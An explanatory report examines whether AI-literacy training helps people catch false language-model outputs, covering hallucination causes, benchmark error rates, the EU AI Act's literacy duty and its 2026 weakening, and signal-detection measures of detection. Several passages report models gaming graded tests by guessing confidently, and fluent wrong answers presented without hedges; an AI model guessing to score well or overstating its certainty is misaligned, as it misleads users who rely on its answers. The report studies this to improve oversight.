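# Does mandatory AI-literacy training help people detect false model outputs?

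## What are false model outputs, and what is training meant to change?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes give answers that read well but are wrong. These are false outputs, and when the model has made up the content, they are usually called hallucinations. Employers, schools and professional bodies increasingly require people who use these systems to take training in AI literacy, the knowledge and skills needed to use AI in an informed way, including judging what it produces. They hope, among other things, that trained people will notice more false outputs. Whether that happens depends a good deal on which part of catching an error a course addresses.

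Some false outputs are entirely made up. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 senior computer engineering students about errors they had encountered. One student had asked a chatbot for the sources behind its answer and received references that do not exist. Searching for the title usually exposes such a reference.

A faulty calculation can be harder to catch. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. One question was how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, and on 4 August Google's Gemini answered 12,210. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news story on the study, the fact-checkers found that Gemini had taken a running total of 14,526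 and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. The running total went up to 1 August, so the answer for January to June wrongly included that day. The subtraction itself was correct, so redoing it would not have revealed the error.

A false output can also misreport a real source. Another student in Shoufan and Esmaeil's survey asked for a summary of a scientific paper and got one with statistics and references that were not in the paper. Someone has to read the paper to catch such errors, because confirming that it exists is not enough.

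### Why fluent answers can be wrong

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which text is likely to come next, based on the text so far and the patterns in its training data. It does not look facts up unless the developer has connected it to a search engine or a set of documents. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace false outputs to the simpler task of deciding whether a given statement is true. A model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will also write some false ones. Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns that recur constantly in the training text, but they can get a minor official's birthday wrong because the date follows no pattern and a wrong date has the same form as the right one.

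Kalai and colleagues also argue that the problem has persisted in the best systems because of how developers grade models. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" whenever the guess has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses a point, the guess earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is above zero only when the model is more likely right than wrong. Developers who tune models to tests without a penalty get models that guess. The Open Data Institute, a British research body, saw this behaviour when it put questions about public services to several chatbots, since replaced by newer ones. The chatbots attempted every query, even where the answer was incomplete or wrong, according to Computer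 Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

Developers also train models on people's ratings of answers, and raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out. This training can remove the hedges that might have helped a reader recognise a guess.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The proof doesn't establish how often errors occur on the questions people actually ask, and the same paper cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. Developers can therefore greatly reduce false outputs, partly by training models to decline to answer, but they may not be able to eliminate them.

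### How often leading models err

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a demanding test of factual recall from the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, has 3,000 open questions in fields such as law, health and business. Each model gets one attempt at each question and no tools, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In autumn 2026, the most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68% correctly.

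Some of the other 32% are refusals or partial answers rather than false outputs. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, which means that when it failed to get a question right, it nearly always declined or gave a partial answer, not that 4% of all its answers are wrong. On an earlier version of the question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of questions correct and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%, or about 24 wrong answers for every hundred questions.

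*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on easier questions. It used 544 elementary prompts, some with images, such as counting the mugs without steam at the front of a picture. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeats and four close variants of each prompt. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at just over 92%. Neither test gives the error rate in a particular office or classroom, which will depend on the task, the model and whether the model can search.

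A falling error rate does not make the remaining errors easier to see. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review how users deal with wrong answers and note that correct and hallucinated responses can be equally fluent, confident and coherent. TRT Haber reported a similar complaint from Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, that answers came in the same confident tone whether they were right, out of date or about something that had not happened yet.

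An improved model can give users fewer warning signs, because it may refuse less often and a refusal is the only failure that anyone can see. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis recorded a rise in correct answers from 65.4% to 67.2%, and a rise in the hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%. Together, these figures imply that wrong answers rose from about 22 to about 24 in a hundred. Refusals and partial answers became less common, and right and wrong answers increased by roughly equal amounts. *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes a similar problem on a small scale, in a reporter's test of the free version of ChatGPT on South Korea's university entrance exam. ChatGPT marked 12 of its 46 mathematics answers as unconfirmed, so a student would have known to check those, but its two wrong answers were among the ones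 it had not marked.

The rarity of errors is itself a problem because it gives users less practice at finding them and less reason to look. Someone who checks one answer in ten will find an error about once in every 50 answers if 20% are wrong, but only about once in every 500 if 2% are.

### Relying too much and relying too little

Over-reliance means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Any fair test of training has to count both, because a course could eliminate over-reliance by persuading people to reject every answer, which would make the model useless to them. Researchers therefore distinguish between how well a person tells wrong answers from right ones (the statistic d′) and how much suspicion that person needs before rejecting an answer (the statistic c).

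Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. It is a common cause of over-reliance, but not the only one. For example, a nurse who looks up a dose, misreads the table and then accepts the model's wrong figure has over-relied on the model despite looking for evidence.

### Four steps to catching an error

To catch a false output, a person has to suspect it, decide to check it, recognise the error and correct it. This sequence adapts a scheme by Blanchard and colleagues, who separate scepticism, verification and reliance. They add that a person may try to check an output and still miss the error. Verification means checking an output against something independent of the model, such as a source, a calculation or an expert.

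A reader may suspect the invented reference because something in the answer looks odd, or because they know that models often get citations wrong. Blanchard and colleagues call these output-based and category-based scepticism. The difference matters because a well-made invention gives the reader no reason for output-based scepticism. A suspicious reader still has to decide that checking is worth five minutes when a deadline is near. The search may then turn up a real paper with a similar title, which the reader may mistake for the one cited. Even a reader who recognises the invention may delete the reference but keep the claim it supported.

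Of 96 usable comments from Shoufan and Esmaeil's students on how they spot hallucinations, 54% described judging the answer directly, most often because it seemed illogical or inconsistent, and 46% described some kind of check. Nearly a third of those checks relied on the same model, for instance by asking it the question again. Repeating a question does expose some guesses. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several of the chatbots in Full Fact's study gave the correct answer, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. But repetition doesn't expose an error that a chatbot makes consistently. TRT Haber reports that several chatbots put a weekly payment to asylum seekers at £8.86, although a rate of £9.95 had replaced it in June 2025. Asking twice, or asking a second chatbot, could have returned the old figure again.

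Because each step depends on the one before, the chance of correcting a false output is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a worker suspects half of the false outputs, checks half of those, recognises the error in 80% of the checks and always corrects the errors they recognise. They correct 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20%, of the false outputs. A course that enabled them to recognise the error in every check would raise that to 25%. One that made them suspect every false output, with the other rates unchanged, would raise it to 40%. Training can therefore perfect one step and still make little difference to the number of errors that get through.

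Research seldom shows which step training has changed. Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate, all cover reliance, but two examine scepticism and six examine verification. When trained people accept fewer wrong answers, they may be checking better or just doubting more.

### What each kind of training aims at

Explaining how models work is meant to change which outputs people suspect of being false. Many of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students pictured the model as a research engine that makes things up when its database has no entry. Someone who believes this would expect errors on obscure topics but might well trust a summary of a paper they had just uploaded. An accurate explanation of text prediction ought to help people judge more sensibly when to be suspicious.

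Lessons in prompting mainly teach people how to word requests to a model so that it gives better answers. They also help with detection when they teach people to ask for sources, which makes answers easier to check. Shoufan and Esmaeil argue that AI literacy has to go beyond prompting and cover how students should detect false outputs and respond to them.

Practice at checking outputs is meant to improve recognition. Learners work through outputs, some of which contain seeded errors (mistakes that a teacher or researcher has planted), and then find out which errors they missed. If learners also have to fix the errors, the exercise trains correction too.

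Workplace rules address whether people check a model's output. If staff must open every cited source before sending out a document, the decision to check isn't left to someone who is tired or hurried. Rules can also cover who must correct an error and who must be told about it. They don't help a person who opens the source but can't see that the model has misreported it.

Many courses will mix these ingredients, and then a good or bad result is hard to credit to any one of them.

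### Knowledge, detection and compulsion

People who discuss AI-literacy training often confuse whether it teaches facts about AI with whether it helps people detect false outputs. The first question is easier to answer, with a quiz before and after training. The second requires a test in which trained and untrained people judge a mixture of right and wrong outputs. The answers can differ. An employee may correctly answer a quiz question about models inventing citations and still paste an invented citation into a report, while a librarian who doesn't know how a language model works may catch it.

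Whether requiring training changes either result is a separate question. Mandatory training is training that a law, employer, court or school requires. A requirement might help by reaching people who would not have signed up and who may have the most to learn. But people might also click through the course just to get a certificate, or employers might buy the shortest course that satisfies the rule. The best study would offer everyone the same course, require it of a randomly chosen half, and test everyone in both halves, including those who never attended. Comparing volunteers with everyone else cannot show the effect of a requirement, because volunteers may have been more careful to begin with.

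Most studies test voluntary training. Their results apply to mandatory training only if people who are required to attend learn about as much as those who choose to. Employers have adopted training requirements with the AI-literacy article of the EU's AI Act in mind.

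## Who must provide AI-literacy training, and what must it cover?

Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires organisations to take measures to address the AI literacy of the people who work for them. It applies to providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and to deployers, which use them under their own authority for professional purposes. An accountancy firm whose staff draft letters with ChatGPT is a deployer, and so is a freelancer who works alone, according to Clemens's *EU AI Act Article 4* (2026). The duty applies regardless of an organisation's size or sector, according to *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a 2025 Q&A, adds that the duty covers organisations outside the EU if people use their systems in the EU or are affected by them there.

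Many organisations therefore fall under it. In 2025, 20% of EU enterprises with ten or more employees used AI, as did 55% of large enterprises, according to official statistics cited in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026), a brief for the European think tank Interface.

Each organisation has to consider its own staff and anyone else who operates or uses AI on its behalf, such as contractors. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Neither this definition nor Article 4 mentions checking outputs or catching errors. An informed user would presumably do both, but an employer could follow the article closely without considering error detection.

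Article 4 requires organisations to take "measures", but it doesn't make training compulsory for any worker, and the Commission has said that it does not intend to impose mandatory training. An employer might choose a compulsory course, an optional workshop or written guidance on particular tools. A European company that trains its staff because of Article 4 is therefore meeting a legal requirement, but its staff may not be required to take the training.

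The effect of requiring training is also hard to measure because the law began to apply to every organisation in the EU on the same day, 2 February 2025. Researchers therefore have no exempt employers there to compare with the rest.

### The two versions of Article 4

The European Union replaced the original wording with a weaker one on 27 July 2026, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The core of the original, quoted by the legal blog Data Protection Report (2025), required organisations to aim at a "sufficient level" of literacy.

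| | 2024 wording | 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a "sufficient level of AI literacy" | Take measures to "support the development of AI literacy" |
| Level that each person must reach | "Sufficient", with no definition | No duty to guarantee any specific level |
| People covered | Staff and others who operate or use AI on the organisation's behalf | The same |
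| What the organisation must take into account | What these people already know, the context of use, and the people on whom it uses AI | The same |
| Help from public authorities | None in Article 4 | The Commission and member states must support organisations, and an EU board of national representatives must issue recommendations |

The *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), written by lawyers at the firm CMS and promoted by Microsoft, describes the change as a move from an expected outcome to an obligation of effort. This slightly overstates the difference. The 2024 wording already required organisations only to take measures to their "best extent", and in 2025, while that wording was in force, the Commission said employers did not have to measure what their employees knew.

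The amendment removed the standard for judging how much staff know. Under the old wording, an authority could have accepted that a company ran a course and still objected that its staff knew too little. Now it would have to object to the measures themselves, which it can still do because they must suit the people and the context. A bank that showed the same ten-minute video to its receptionists and its credit analysts might find it hard to explain how the video took account of their different work.

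### Why the EU softened the duty

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act contained no general literacy duty. The European Parliament added one during negotiations, and in November 2025 the Commission tried to remove it. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have ended organisations' direct duty and instead required the Commission and the member states to encourage organisations to provide literacy, through training opportunities, information and exchanges of good practice. The separate training duties for high-risk systems would have stayed.

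The Commission argued that the AI-literacy rule was ineffective because a single rule could not suit every kind of organisation. It also argued that the rule created paperwork and costs, particularly for smaller companies, and that AI literacy should be a strategic priority whether or not the law required it.

The Commission's evidence came largely from consultations on a wider package of digital rules, including a call for evidence with 513 responses and a panel with written replies from 106 small and medium-sized companies. Such consultations can show that companies find a duty vague or expensive, but not whether workers learned anything because of it. In November 2025, no authority had yet had the power to enforce the AI-literacy duty. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, on the grounds that its amendments were technical.

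An observation by Velasco and colleagues supports keeping a training duty. They write that companies train people mainly to be productive, which means teaching them to get good output from a tool. The law concerns whether people understand how systems fail. People can be skilled at prompting and still not recognise misleading output, so without a duty, employers may well skip the part of literacy that matters most for detecting false outputs.

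But Velasco and colleagues also see a weakness in the current duty. The Commission neither requires a certificate nor treats any course as proof of compliance, so sellers have a strong incentive to offer courses that look compliant but don't test whether anyone has learned anything. A legal duty can therefore increase the amount of training without improving its quality.

The European Parliament adopted its own amendments to the proposal on 26 March 2026. Negotiators expected a deal in late April but reached one in May. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that a disagreement over a list of regulated products caused the delay, so AI literacy was not the cause. Parliament's resolution of 16 June, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), replaced the March amendments with the agreed text. The Council, which represents the member states, approved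 that text on 29 June.

The compromise left the duty with organisations, at a lower standard, and required the Commission and member states to help. The explanatory notes to the final law repeat the complaint about burdens on smaller companies, but replace the Commission's claim that the old duty was ineffective with a statement that strict obligations would not suit every organisation. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomed the outcome as a pragmatic adjustment. AI Campus is a German provider of free AI courses, so it had an interest in the duty being kept.

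### What official guidance says about content

The Commission's 2025 answers set out a minimum. An organisation should give its people a general understanding of AI, including how it works, which systems the organisation uses, and what opportunities and dangers they bring. It should consider whether it develops AI or only uses it, and what employees need to know about the risks of those systems. It should then fit its measures to what people already know and what they use AI for. Asking staff to read a system's instructions will often not be enough. Even a degree in AI development may not be enough, since an engineer may not know the particular tool's risks or its legal side.

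In one answer, the European Commission says that a company whose employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text must comply with the AI-literacy requirement, and that those employees should know about the specific risks, "for example hallucination".

An advertising agency could probably meet this minimum with an hour's talk that explains roughly how a language model produces text, points out that the agency is a deployer, and warns that ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts. The Commission's answers would not oblige the agency to find out whether its copywriters can spot an invented statistic. Of the four steps to catching an error, the talk would mainly address suspicion. It would teach copywriters that some outputs are false, but not which ones to check or how.

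The Bundesnetzagentur suggests building literacy in stages. Staff would first learn the basics of data and AI, including language models and general risks, and then the technical and legal aspects of the systems their organisation uses. Role-specific training would follow. The regulator stresses that this list is neither binding nor complete. It doesn't mention practice at checking outputs, although an employer could include this in the role play that the regulator suggests for teaching about risks. It also recommends that organisations evaluate whether their measures have met their objectives, so an employer that made detection an objective would have a reason to test it.

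The Commission updated its questions and answers on 27 July 2026, the day the new Article 4 took effect. The passages Clemens quotes from the update closely match the 2025 text. In both versions, the Commission says that employers need no certificate, that no single format suits everyone, and that employees who use ChatGPT for advertising copy or translation should know about hallucination. The weaker legal standard has therefore not changed the official advice on false outputs.

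Clemens, who runs a marketplace for freelancers, treats the duty as modest. He advises people who work alone to write a one-page note on the tools they use and the risks, and to keep a short record of what they have learned. He thinks anyone who can explain why a language model invents sources has done more than enough, though this tests only knowledge. His template for the note also includes a promise to check facts before delivery, which comes closer to detection because it commits the freelancer to looking for errors.

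Employers can find examples in a public collection of literacy programmes, which draws on two surveys, according to the EU portal data.europa.eu. The Commission warns that copying a programme does not guarantee compliance, and that publishing a programme does not mean the Commission endorses it.

Velasco and colleagues propose a more demanding scheme, in which everyone in an organisation would learn that AI can fabricate output. People whose jobs require AI would also learn how their systems fail and how to interpret and verify the output. Those who oversee high-risk systems would learn to recognise malfunctions and override the system, and their employer would have to document an assessment of their competence. Occasional chatbot users would need only general awareness.

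According to the brief, there is also no published evidence that any AI-literacy programme, corporate or public, does what Article 4 calls for. This claim is about whole programmes, so it is compatible with experiments in which a particular lesson helps.

### Stricter duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act sets stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk because they could harm people's health, safety or rights. These include systems for recruitment, credit scoring and education. Drafting or summarising documents with Microsoft's Copilot is not a high-risk use, according to CMS. But a recruitment team that uses Microsoft's tools to build an agent that scores and ranks candidates may well have created a high-risk system.

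Article 26 requires a deployer of a high-risk AI system to assign its oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority. This goes further than Article 4 because the organisation must put particular people in charge of watching the system and give them the power to act on what they notice. An organisation would not satisfy the rule by assigning oversight to a trained recruiter who isn't allowed to change a ranking they distrust.

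Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is the part of the rules that comes closest to addressing why people accept wrong answers. CMS comments that design alone cannot prevent automation bias, and that overseers need training to challenge the system's results. However, the article refers to awareness, and someone who is aware of automation bias in general may still accept a wrong score when busy.

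The 2026 amendment postponed both articles without changing their substance. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the rules for high-risk uses such as employment, education and law enforcement will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The EU delayed the rules because technical standards were not ready and some national authorities were not in place. As of December 2026, Article 4 is the only one of these duties that applies.

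According to CMS, a provider that lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date can keep supplying the same model after that date without meeting the stricter rules, as long as the design does not change.

### Who enforces Article 4

National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale comply with EU law, enforce Article 4. Their powers to do so began on 2 August 2026, eighteen months after the duty itself. In Germany the authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, under a national law that took effect on 29 July.

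Penalties depend on national law and can differ between member states. The Commission says that they must be proportionate and take account of how serious the breach was and whether it was intentional or negligent. It also says that a penalty is more likely where there is proof that a lack of training or guidance caused an incident. Authorities that wait for incidents will mostly hear about false outputs that caused visible harm, and seldom about those that employees passed on without anyone noticing.

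People harmed may also be able to sue under national law, although the AI Act creates no right to compensation. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, especially if harm results, and advises organisations to document what they do.

At the end of August 2026, Clemens knew of no plans for door-to-door checks on freelancers. Neither he nor Velasco and colleagues, who published a brief the same week, reported a fine or an order under Article 4. Authorities had held their powers for less than a month, so the lack of cases is weak evidence of how strict they will be.

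### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

Velasco and colleagues describe the EU as the only region with a binding AI-literacy duty that covers the whole economy. Their comparison supports this claim, but it includes only three other countries.

In the United States, a presidential order promotes AI literacy through schools, teacher training and apprenticeships, but does not require employers to take part. The voluntary risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency, recommends that organisations give personnel risk training relevant to their duties, but does not use the term "AI literacy".

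British employers have no general duty to provide AI training, but the government aims to train 10 million workers by 2030, a target it raised from 7.5 million in January 2026. It is working with companies including Google, Microsoft and IBM. Skills England, a public body, has published a benchmark for what courses should contain, while the EU offers no common standard for course content. A free website offers short courses that match the benchmark, and people who complete them earn a government-backed digital badge.

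China requires people to learn about AI in schools rather than workplaces. In May 2025 its education ministry required primary and secondary schools to teach AI. Cities began making the courses compulsory that autumn, and Beijing enrolled about 1.8 million pupils. This training is more fully mandatory than training under Article 4, because the pupils themselves must attend.

The claim about the EU covers only economy-wide requirements. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that other jurisdictions require training in particular sectors, and some courts and professional bodies set their own requirements for lawyers who use AI. A comparison of the United States, the United Kingdom and China shows that each has tried to spread AI literacy without placing a general legal duty on employers, but it can't rule out such a duty elsewhere.

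## How can the ability to catch false outputs be measured?

To test whether a course has helped staff catch false outputs, an employer can show them a mix of right and wrong model outputs and ask which they would accept. Staff can accept or reject each output, and the output can be right or wrong, so there are four possible results.

| | Person rejects the output | Person accepts the output |
|---|---|---|
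| **Output is wrong** | Error caught | Error missed (over-reliance) |
| **Output is right** | Good answer lost (under-reliance) | Good answer used |

A measure of this ability has to count how often people reject correct outputs as well as how often they reject wrong ones. Otherwise, someone who rejects everything without reading it scores 100%. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a mild version of this problem in language models. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, and together they rejected at least 99% of the wrong ones. A score based only on caught errors would not show that one of the five also rejected many correct recommendations. Its share of these mistakes rose from 58% to 96% as the recommendations came with longer accounts of how carefully another model had supposedly checked them.

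The percentage of all decisions that are correct doesn't measure how well people catch false outputs. If 5% of outputs are false, a person who accepts every output is correct 95% of the time but catches none of the false ones.

### Discrimination and the response threshold

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, deals with this by using both rows of the table. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. The theory assumes that each output arouses some amount of suspicion in the reader. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but there is overlap, since a clumsy right answer can look worse than a fluent wrong one. The reader rejects any output that arouses more suspicion than some personal threshold. Two formulas separate how well the reader tells the outputs apart from where that threshold lies:

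d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of wrong outputs that the person rejects, and F is the share of right outputs they reject. The function z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It takes a share and gives the point on a bell curve with that share of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1. Similarly, z(0.16) is about −1.

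The statistic d′ measures discrimination, which here means how well a person tells wrong outputs from right ones. In the simplest form of signal detection theory, a person's levels of suspicion toward right and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains. At a d′ of 0, the person rejects right and wrong outputs at the same rate. At a d′ of 1, a person with no bias toward accepting or rejecting outputs rejects about 69% of the wrong ones and 31% of the right ones.

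The statistic c measures the response threshold. It is 0 for a person with no leaning toward accepting or rejecting answers, positive for someone who needs a lot of suspicion before rejecting an answer, and negative for someone who rejects readily. A course that only makes people more suspicious lowers c and leaves d′ unchanged.

The formulas don't work when a person rejects all or none of the outputs of one kind, because z is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction, adding 0.5 to the number of positive responses (here, rejections) and 1 to the number of items. Someone who rejects all ten wrong outputs and all ten right ones then has an H and an F of 10.5/11, or about 95%. Their c is about −1.7 and their d′ is 0, so they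 showed no ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, despite a perfect score on the simple count.

### An invented example

Suppose an employee judges 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, before a course and judges a similar set afterwards. All the numbers here are made up.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 50) | 20 (40%) | 30 (60%) |
| Right outputs rejected (of 950) | 95 (10%) | 190 (20%) |
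| Discrimination, d′ | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| Response threshold, c | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Correct decisions (of 1,000) | 875 | 790 |

Before the course, z(H) is −0.25 and z(F) is −1.28, so d′ is −0.25 + 1.28 = 1.03 and c is (0.25 + 1.28)/2, or about 0.77. After the course, z(H) is 0.25 and z(F) is −0.84, so d′ is 1.09 and c is 0.29.

The employee now catches ten more wrong outputs but also rejects 95 more right ones, and is barely better at telling the two apart, as measured by d′. Greater suspicion alone explains most of the extra catches. With the old d′, an employee who became wary enough to reject 20% of the right outputs would also have rejected about 57% of the wrong ones, or 29 of the 50. If the employee had instead caught 30 wrong outputs while still rejecting only 10% of the right ones, d′ would have risen to 1.53.

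Rejecting 9.5 more good answers for each extra error caught is still worthwhile if missing an error does more than 9.5 times as much harm as rejecting a good answer. If rejecting an answer means spending five minutes checking it, the 105 extra rejections take 525 minutes, or about 53 minutes per extra error caught. That time is probably worth spending for a hospital pharmacist checking doses, but not for someone drafting office party invitations. The best threshold depends on how common errors are, how well the person tells errors from good answers, and the harms and benefits of each outcome, according to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018).

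Researchers seldom report both discrimination and the response threshold. Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate, they list only one as measuring both. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticizes evaluations of AI aids for usually focusing on accuracy and on how often people agree with the AI, because neither figure reveals a change in the threshold.

Even a measure that uses both rows can mislead. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people online to solve logic problems from the American law school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers recorded how often people followed good advice and how often they resisted bad advice. Warnings and similar interventions reduced over-reliance but generally didn't make reliance more appropriate.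 The researchers also divided the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice. In the invented example, this ratio would rise from 0.90/0.60 = 1.5 to 0.80/0.40 = 2, an apparent improvement of a third with hardly any change in d′, so it is safer to look at the two rates themselves.

### From self-ratings to finished work

Besides recording whether people accept or reject outputs, researchers can use measures that don't require anyone to look at a false output. The easiest is to ask people how AI-literate they are, for example whether they agree that they are skilled in using AI for daily tasks. Another is a knowledge test, in which people answer questions that have right answers, such as which of four statements about generative AI is false.

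Accept-or-reject choices are the most direct measure of detection, but a person can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. Chen and colleagues therefore also recorded whether the checker named the actual fault, which it did in 98% of the catches. Researchers could ask people to name the fault too. An employee who rejected a report because of its tone would then not be credited with catching the invented statistic in it.

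Researchers have to watch people or log what they do on screen to see whether they check a model's outputs. Blanchard and colleagues recommend recording attempts to verify separately from successful ones. They describe a study by Liu and colleagues that logged 77 people working with a model whose answers contained plausible misinformation planted by the researchers. People who over-relied heavily on the model often pasted in whole paragraphs and didn't read the task properly at the start. Logs may miss a phone call to a colleague and can't show whether someone understood the page they opened. *Perceived and demonstrated generative AI literacy in engineering problem solving* instead asked students how often they check. Logs are better than this kind of self-report, because people who have just learned that checking is expected may report more of it without doing more.

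Employers care most about the quality of the finished work, because an error that someone notices but leaves in the report still does harm. But quality is a poor measure of detection because so many other things affect it. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. Participants who had help from a language model identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases, although the models alone identified them in 94.9%. We can't tell from these figures how many people left symptoms out of their questions and how many ignored a correct answer.

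A good evaluation of a course would therefore test whether trainees accept or reject model outputs, record any checking they do, and inspect their final work. Few employers are likely to do all three, because a questionnaire takes only ten minutes.

### How valid are AI-literacy scales?

*A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) found 16 scales, of which 13 rely on self-ratings and three test performance. Most had good internal consistency, which means that people answer related questions in similar ways. This is weak evidence that a scale measures ability, because a questionnaire can also measure confidence very consistently.

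Two other properties matter more for judging a course. One is responsiveness, the ability to detect change over time, and only three of the 16 scales had any evidence of it. The other is measurement error, which determines how large a gain must be before it can be taken as real, and nobody had examined it for any of the scales. If average scores rise from 60 to 64 after a course, an employer using one of these scales can't tell whether the staff have improved. Nobody had tested whether translated scales work as the originals do, either, which is a serious gap for a company with staff in several countries. Lintner could not check the scales against an accepted standard because none existed in January 2024.

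*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reports, in an update that runs to August 2026, that researchers have since published more performance tests. Verí also pooled three studies that had given the same people a self-rating scale and a test. The correlation between the two was 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The exact figure is not very reliable, because all three studies come from one research programme and the largest reports a correlation and a significance level that are inconsistent with each other.

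Other studies have found stronger, though still weak, correlations between self-ratings and test scores. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on several aspects of literacy among 288 Taiwanese teachers and found correlations between 0.07 and 0.24. The study of engineering students found 0.265. Even at that level, self-ratings account for only about 7% of the variation in test scores. If staff rate themselves more highly after a course, that shows they feel more capable, but it is weak evidence that they are more capable.

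Courses may raise confidence faster than knowledge. Of the 186 teachers in Zhang and colleagues' sample who had already learned about AI literacy, 75 belonged to a group that rated itself slightly above average but scored average or below on the test. The paper's results section reports overestimation only among teachers with earlier training, but its discussion contradicts this by describing overestimation as milder among them than among the others. Either way, a single survey could not show that training caused the overconfidence.

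Questions about habits may be more useful than questions about ability. Verí describes a 13-question scale by Lau and colleagues that covers verification, motivation and reflection. People who scored higher on it also judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task that used a GPT model. This is some of the best evidence that a questionnaire can predict detection. But a course could raise people's scores without improving their detection, by teaching them which answers sound responsible.

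Knowledge tests have a different weakness. Their designers rarely compare the scores with success at catching errors. Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, developed a careful 51-question test with 514 adults. They compared its scores with people's professional backgrounds and a five-question quiz on technical, mainly IT, knowledge, neither of which involves catching a false output. Verí reports that another test, GLAT, predicted students' performance on tasks with generative AI better than their self-ratings did. This is closer to measuring error detection, although a student can do well on such a task without encountering a false output.

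Tests also go out of date. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) adapted an existing test for a US Navy robotics programme, dropping 17 questions as esoteric, outdated or off topic. One was written on the assumption that irony would expose a chatbot because AI could not understand it. The 13 trainees who took the revised test improved on short quizzes given before and after each AI lesson, but their scores on the literacy test did not rise significantly. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest gain. Each quiz repeated the same questions after the lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from memory.

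Bogart and colleagues got better results with questions that described a work situation, such as a model trained on vague maintenance reports, and asked what would go wrong. Scores on these questions correlated more closely with performance on two of three other practical tasks than literacy test scores did. Only ten people had complete results, but it makes sense that a test would predict job performance better when it resembles the job.

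### Why laboratory results may not carry over

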